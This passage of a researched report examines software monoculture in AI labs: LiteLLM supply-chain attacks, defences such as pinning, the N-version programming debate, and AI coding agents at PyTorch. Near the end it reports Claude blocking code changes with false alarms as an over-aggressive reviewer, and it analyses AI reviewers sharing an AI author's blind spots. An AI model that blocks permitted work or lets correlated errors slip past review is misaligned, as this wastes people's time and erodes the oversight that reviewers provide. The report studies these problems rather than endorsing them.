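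LiteLLM had also begun signing its Docker images. A digital signature lets users check that a file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. If LiteLLM had signed its Python packages before March, users who checked signatures could have rejected the two malicious versions, because the attackers made them outside the official system. But in October, LiteLLM's own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious release, so a valid signature showed only that the release came from the official system.

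In November, LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with keyless signing, which ties each signature to the identity of the system that made the release, so an attacker can no longer steal a key and sign files elsewhere. The new method would probably not have exposed the October release, because that release came from the expected system.

Pinning protects users even when the maintainers have lost control of their release system. A company that had pinned LiteLLM 1.82.6 in March or 1.106.2 in October would not have received the malicious versions. The pin has to be exact, since a Docker label such as "main-stable" moves to a new image whenever the maintainers publish one. It also has to cover the packages that other packages install. Engineers can also record a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact file they expect. A hash check would have rejected the false torchtriton package in 2022,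 which had the real package's name but different contents.

Pinned versions have to be updated eventually, and many teams wait a while after a new release before adopting it. A one-day wait would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks but not the PyTorch attack, which lasted about five days. Waiting also works only if someone else finds the malware in the meantime.

Waiting to install updates leaves known vulnerabilities open. Users of LMDeploy who waited a day before installing a security fix would still have had the flaw when attacks began. A fix can also help attackers by showing them which part of the old code was wrong. LiteLLM (2026) argues that AI agents can now turn a public fix into an attack before most users have upgraded. On 27 October it announced that a private registry would offer early access to fixes for the most severe flaws. Users without access would stay vulnerable until the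 public release.

| Defence | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | A known vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking signatures | would have worked if LiteLLM had signed its packages | no help | no help |
| Exact pins | protected users | protected users | keep the flaw until someone moves the pin |
| Waiting a day | protected users | protected users | leaves the flaw open for longer |
| Isolated build system | would probably have stopped the attack | did not stop it | no help |

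A private mirror, a company's own store of approved packages, can handle both security flaws and tampered releases if somebody manages it. The company can hold back ordinary updates for a week and let an urgent security fix through as soon as an engineer has reviewed it. A mirror that copies everything from PyPI automatically would have copied the malicious versions, and might have kept them after PyPI removed the originals.

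### Known harm to frontier labs

The clearest link to the leading labs is through Mercor, a supplier that recruits experts to write and grade training data. Mercor said in spring 2026 that it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM compromise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had been its clients. Mercor linked its breach to the March releases, but its statement does not establish which labs' data, if any, the attackers took.

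In May 2026, attackers also tampered with mistralai, the Python package for calling Mistral's models. LiteLLM's incident reports describe the coordinated attack, which hit more than 170 packages. The malware ran on the computers of people who used version 2.4.6 of mistralai, so it directly endangered Mistral's customers. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service without using the package.

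There is no public evidence that ShadowMQ, the LMCache flaw or any of these tampered releases led to the theft of a frontier lab's weights or changed how a lab trained one of its models. The tampered releases were built to steal passwords and keys. In October, the attacker searched LiteLLM's internal systems mainly for keys to AI companies' services, which would let a thief run models at someone else's expense.

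A tampered release of PyTorch or vLLM could do more damage than one of LiteLLM, because the first two run on the machines that hold the weights. An attacker could try to copy the weights, or alter the arithmetic slightly to cause a silent error. Labs that install software from a reviewed internal copy would be harder to attack this way, but few have said publicly how they check the packages they use.

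## Whether more varied software would be safer

Many labs install the same PyTorch packages, so a bug or a tampered release could reach all of them. If each lab ran different software, a single bug or attack would reach fewer labs, but there would be more code to maintain and fewer people checking each part of it. Security researchers argued about this trade-off long before large language models existed. They called a population of computers running the same software a monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop.

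### The monoculture debate

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance of desktop computing put whole societies at risk. Worms such as Slammer and NIMDA spread easily between Windows machines because nearly all of them had the same vulnerabilities. A spare server protects a company against a random hardware failure, but not against an attack on a flaw that both servers share. Geer and colleagues concluded that only different software can stop attacks from spreading this way, and wanted governments to help break the monoculture. A trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft published the report, though it said the seven authors reached their conclusions independently.

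One of the seven, Bruce Schneier, later found flaws in the argument. In *Software Monoculture*, a 2010 post on his blog Schneier on Security, he wrote that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two configured by less expert staff. He also thought variety would not help much because companies can choose between only a few operating systems, whereas potatoes in South America come in hundreds of varieties. Two operating systems, he wrote, are "little better than one". The choice of frameworks for large models is similarly narrow, since most labs use PyTorch or JAX.

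In 2007 the US Air Force was planning to put almost identical software on all its new desktop computers, and it asked a workshop of experts about the risks. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports the workshop's findings, which depend on the kind of attack.

| Attack | What the attacker exploits | Effect of identical software |
|---|---|---|
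| Configuration | a mistake by the person who set up the machine | helps, because experts can prepare one careful setup for everyone |
| Technology | a mistake by the programmers | harms, because every machine has the same mistake |
| Trust | one computer's trust in another | needs separate defences, though variety makes it likelier that one machine is weak enough to let the attacker in |

The experts believed, without data, that configuration mistakes were the most common weakness, and they advised the Air Force to go ahead. They also wanted it to add variety automatically. One method, address space randomization, stores a program's data in different places in memory on each machine. An attack that relies on a particular location then usually crashes the program instead of taking it over. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) called a monoculture with automated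 diversity "a very sensible defense".

This advice applies to some security flaws in AI software. The LMCache flaw of October 2026, for example, was a programming mistake, but it mainly endangered operators who had opened the component to a network. A standard, carefully checked setup would have protected many of them.

Randomization does not protect against arithmetic errors, however. It changes where a program stores its numbers but not what it calculates, so code that averages losses incorrectly gives the same wrong answer on every machine. To detect such an error, a lab needs a correct answer from somewhere else, such as a program that other people wrote.

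### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers have long hoped that separately written programs would have different bugs. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a thousand, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a million.

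*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students wrote 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random cases and compared its 241 results per case with those of a 28th program, which had already passed several million tests.

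The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. If the failures had been independent, more than one program would have failed on about 126 of the million cases. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many.

| Programs that failed on the same case | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 to 8 | 46 |

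Kernel developers could also make some of these mistakes. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

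Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students disputed the result, describing the programs as small, poorly tested class assignments written without a disciplined process. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in every UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The UCLA study said to contradict them had counted identical faults but had not tested whether programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults look unrelated.

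A NASA-led group that included one of the critics then tested 20 programs from four universities and also found that failures were not independent. Michael Lyu, another of the critics, later ran a further experiment. Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the correlation of faults a debatable topic in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

Taking a majority vote of three versions greatly reduced failures in the experiment, which is sometimes remembered as proof that separate versions are useless. A single program failed on about 700 cases in a million, and a majority of three failed on about 40. In theory, a majority of three independent programs would have failed on only about one.

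AI labs need to detect errors more than they need to correct them by majority vote, and the results are even better for detection. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that when one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same case only about 2% of the time, so comparing two programs would have exposed at least 98% of the failures.

Comparing training software would probably work less well. The students' programs had at most about a thousand lines and gave yes-or-no answers. Rounding had caused false disagreements in an earlier version of the experiment, so Knight and Leveson gave all the students the same function for comparing numbers. Training frameworks share no such function, so engineers must first remove harmless rounding differences, as OpGuard does, or decide how large a difference to ignore.

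### The component-sharing hypothesis

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied a related question about other shared parts of AI systems. In *Picking on the Same Person*, they proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which predicts that organisations whose AI systems share components will tend to fail the same people. For instance, if every employer screens applications with similar software, the same applicant may be rejected everywhere.

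They measured this by dividing the rate at which all the systems fail the same person by the rate expected if the failures were independent. If two systems each fail 10% of people independently, both would fail 1% of people. If both fail 3%, the ratio is 3. In the earlier example of two labs that share a fifth of their risk of releasing a faulty model, the ratio is 4.6.

Bommasani and colleagues first tested shared training data. In one experiment they trained three models on US census records to predict a person's employment, income and health insurance. They used either the same people's records for all three models or separate samples of the same size. Sharing the records usually raised the ratio but hardly changed the models' accuracy, so evaluating each model alone would have missed the effect. In some cases, though, the separate samples gave equal or higher ratios.

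The results for shared models were mixed. Two image classifiers had to recognise earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Contrary to the hypothesis, classifiers built on CLIP, a public image model, had a lower ratio than classifiers trained from scratch. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the classifiers trained from scratch had learned quirks of the celebrity photographs, whereas CLIP was trained on far more varied images. Among the CLIP-based classifiers, those that kept CLIP's weights fixed had a higher ratio than those that adjusted them, as the hypothesis predicts.

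The results of these experiments are easy to overstate. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), for example, cites them as support for the hypothesis without mentioning that they were mixed. The experiments also don't show what happens when labs share a library. Bommasani and colleagues name PyTorch as an example of sharing in machine learning, but they varied only the data and the models. To test the effect of sharing a library, researchers would have to train one group of models with the same library and another with several, keep the data and design constant, and compare the ratios.

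### What labs and researchers gain from shared code

When many labs use the same code, one fix can help all of them. PyTorch's developers found that programmers often passed a certain kind of symbolic value incorrectly when building a graph of a model's operations. According to PyTorch (2026), the mistake had caused three bugs in PyTorch's compiler and six in code that prepares models for Arm chips. PyTorch now prints a warning when it detects the mistake and will soon refuse to run the code, which will protect developers who don't know about the problem. A lab with its own compiler would have to find the mistake on its own.

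Maintaining separate systems takes a lot of engineering work, even for a large company. Facebook once had two frameworks, PyTorch and Caffe2, and dropped Caffe2 partly to avoid the work of maintaining both, according to Meta's *PyTorch builds the future of AI and machine learning at Facebook*. A small lab would struggle to write even one. Without public training libraries, kernels and serving engines, far fewer organisations could train or adapt a large model, and those that did would have fewer engineers to find mistakes in their software.

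Sharing also helps outside researchers check a lab's work. In September 2026, a PyTorch engineer used torchtitan to reproduce the first 23% of the pretraining loss curve for the Allen Institute's OLMo 3. The run took four days on 512 H100 GPUs and was possible because the institute had published its data, code and training recipe. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic could do the same for GPT-6.2 or Claude, whatever libraries those labs use.

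Identical programs can share the work of watching for attacks. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed that many copies of one application monitor themselves for flaws and warn the others when they find one. If monitoring every part of a program would double its running time, 100 copies that each monitored a different hundredth would each run about 1% slower. This works for crashes and recognisable attacks, but not for silent errors, because the copies don't detect them.

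### How long bugs survive when many people use the code

Advocates of open-source software often argue that a large number of users will find its faults quickly. The bugs described earlier in shared AI libraries support this only for faults that users can see.

| Fault | Time in public code | What users could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Error loading local files in Transformers 4.57.2 | one day | the model did not load properly |
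| DeepSpeed using only the first micro-batch | more than a year | weaker results and small gradient norms |
| Average of averages in Transformers | at least three years | a slightly different loss |
| Race in PyTorch's embedding kernel | about seven years | rare instability in training |

PyTorch has far more users than DeepSpeed, yet its bug lasted longest. Even a million users may miss a bug if each sees only a slightly worse loss and blames their own settings. Finding a fault is also not enough, since a developer reported the averaging error in 2021, three years before the repair. But these cases are well known, and people are more likely to write about a bug that lasted seven years than one that lasted a week. The cases show that a silent error can survive for years in popular code, but not how often this happens.

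A large number of users can also produce more reports and proposed code changes, called pull requests, than the maintainers can handle. PyTorch's *PR Count increase as of May 2026* (2026) reports a sharp rise in pull requests from both regular and new contributors, without a matching rise in the number accepted. The developer who compiled the figures suspected that many of the new proposals were poor and noted that the project had already been short of reviewers. *PyTorch Backlog Intelligence*, an outside survey by cjc0013, counted 14,548 issues and 2,064 pull requests with labels that assign them to a team or part of the code. Many of the issues are requests rather than bugs, but someone has to read them to tell which are which.

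### Getting some of the benefits of variety

Labs can compromise between a single shared stack and a private one each by running the same job in two existing programs and investigating any difference. A post on Regehr's blog proposes this for C compilers, since dozens already exist and nobody has to pay for new ones. AI labs can do the same with PyTorch and JAX, or with vLLM and SGLang. Limozin and colleagues found DeepSpeed's optimizer bug after comparing OpenRLHF with verl, and ByteDance solved four of its 20 cases by comparing two of its own frameworks.

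Most of the work of such a comparison falls to the lab, whose engineers have to reproduce the model in a second program and explain every harmless difference. Investors hoping to profit from vLLM or SGLang already fund much of the development of these rival serving engines. But the engines are less independent than they appear, because SGLang copied code with a security flaw from vLLM, and both can call the same attention kernels.

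Running a model on several kinds of chip offers a similar check. The compiler fault that harmed Claude's answers in 2025 was specific to Google's TPUs, so it did not affect Anthropic's other chips. PyTorch runs on a growing range of hardware, and its *Your Guide to Hardware Acceleration & Compute Infrastructure* (2026) lists chips from Google, Amazon, Intel, AMD, IBM and Arm. Chip makers have a commercial reason to pay for much of this work. PyTorch's 2026 conference programme describes a system that tests changes to PyTorch on other projects' chips. Its developers say it cuts the time to notice a failure on Huawei's Ascend chips and on RISC-V chips from days to minutes. Using several kinds of chip can't reveal mistakes in code that they all share, such as a wrong formula for a gradient.

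Conformance tests would let every project check its code against the same correct answers. A test for the averaging error could use the earlier example of two micro-batches with 10 and 90 tokens, and any library that returned 3.0 instead of 2.2 would fail. The test would run in under a second, and maintainers of each library could use it instead of writing their own.

Most of the effort in writing tests goes into deciding what the right answers are. LeanDojo's *Example Walkthroughs* contains a "Bug Zoo" that could be a starting point. Its small examples use Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to define correct behaviour for attention masks, KV caches, tokenizer boundaries and other common sources of error. At the serving stage, Moonshot already has a working test for companies that host its model Kimi K2, which it has paid for because poor hosting harms the model's reputation. But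 tests cover only the cases someone has thought of, and even a good test might miss a race condition that depends on rare tokens.

Labs could also agree to update at different times. If two of five labs installed each release immediately and the others waited two weeks, a fault found in that time would reach only two of them. This would have limited the LiteLLM attacks, which people noticed within hours, but not have helped with an error that took seven years to find. The early adopters would take most of the risk from new faults, and the others would run software with known vulnerabilities for longer. Labs already update on different schedules for their own reasons, but there is no known agreement to stagger updates.

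None of this helps much if maintainers have no time to investigate reports and review repairs. Suppose a year of extra review would cost $3 million and save each of ten labs $1 million. The labs would gain a net $7 million in total, but no lab would have a reason to pay for it alone. Some companies do pay because the software is important to their business. Meta employs many of PyTorch's developers, and Inferact and RadixArk employ maintainers of serving engines. Member companies also support the PyTorch Foundation, but rivals that contribute nothing can use the results for free.

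| Measure | Who would bear most of the cost | Who already does something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two implementations | the lab that runs both | ByteDance; Limozin and colleagues |
| Supporting several kinds of chip | labs and chip makers | Anthropic, Zhipu and PyTorch |
| Conformance tests | whoever writes and maintains the tests | Moonshot, for services that host its model |
| Staggered updates | labs that update first | no known joint scheme |
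| Paid maintenance | employers, foundation members and investors | Meta, Inferact and RadixArk |

Comparing implementations is the best of these methods for finding silent errors, because nobody has to guess in advance what might be wrong. Conformance tests take less work per project and can catch a known error when another library repeats it.

### When AI writes the code

AI coding agents weaken the argument that variety costs too much. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that programmers have started generating many versions of the same program because language models have made this cheap. Edward Yang, a PyTorch developer at Meta, similarly asked in a post for PyTorch (2026) why it matters that software is written in PyTorch if AI will eventually be able to rewrite any stack from scratch.

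However, versions written by AI may share more mistakes than versions written by people. An agent may start from the same public code as its rivals, as NVIDIA's agent did when it improved on FlashAttention-4. Different models also tend to give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports this pattern in two collections of benchmark results, covering 349 and 71 models, and in a task involving résumés. It was stronger when both models were accurate overall. In one collection, a model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

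Asking more models may help less than expected. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models. Those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them.

Both studies used tasks other than programming. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, but a program can be wrong in many more ways, so two faulty kernels might still give different results. However, Knight and Leveson's students made some of the same mistakes even though they were writing programs, not choosing from a list of answers. If several models mishandle the same boundary case, labs that ask different models for private code could still end up with the same bug.

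The same problem arises when AI reviews shared code. As ezyang (2025), in *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs*, Yang wrote that models had produced code too sloppy for PyTorch early that year, but that by December many of the changes he submitted and reviewed involved substantial AI help. In *PyTorch's playbook for AI coding* (2026), from May, he set out rules for the project:

- A person must read every line of AI-written code that goes into the main repository and take responsibility for it.
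- Reviewers should put their questions to an AI model first and ask the author only about what remains unresolved.
- Experiments with unreviewed AI code belong in separate repositories, and each needs a responsible owner.

PyTorch developers can call on Claude in discussions of bugs and proposed changes. Claude also sorts incoming reports, though PyTorch's *triaging issues* forbids it to close bug reports or mark them as high priority without a person's approval. A tool described in PyTorch's *mergedog* (2026) lets Claude fix simple test failures in changes that a person has already read and approved.

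The developers also plan more automation. An AI checker will look for specific mistakes that human reviewers forget to check for, but it won't replace their review. A second system will automatically accept low-risk changes, but only from maintainers who can already approve changes to those files. For those changes, the author may be the only person who reads the code.

Yang (2026) wrote in *AI Agents* in October that Claude had been too aggressive as a reviewer, and he drew up guidance on which problems should block a change. False alarms like these waste time, but people can see them and adjust the instructions, whereas they get no such warning when the AI author and the AI reviewer both miss a mistake.

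Suppose AI agents write 1,000 changes and 20 contain a serious mistake. A reviewer who misses a fifth of mistakes, independently of the author, would let four through. A model reviewer that can't detect half of the author's mistakes and misses a fifth of the rest would let 12 through. These numbers are invented, and PyTorch has not published the rate at which Claude misses errors in code written by Claude or by other models. A lab that never uses Claude would still receive any mistakes Claude missed in PyTorch.

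Using another company's model as the reviewer would probably help, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* suggests that even unrelated models make many of the same mistakes. Yang's playbook mentions a more promising approach that PyTorch has not yet tried. The project could accept AI code that nobody has read if it comes with a verifier, a separate, human-reviewed program that checks the code's output. Labs could then use many different AI-written kernels with the same short verifier, though a mistake in the verifier could let the same error through in all of them.
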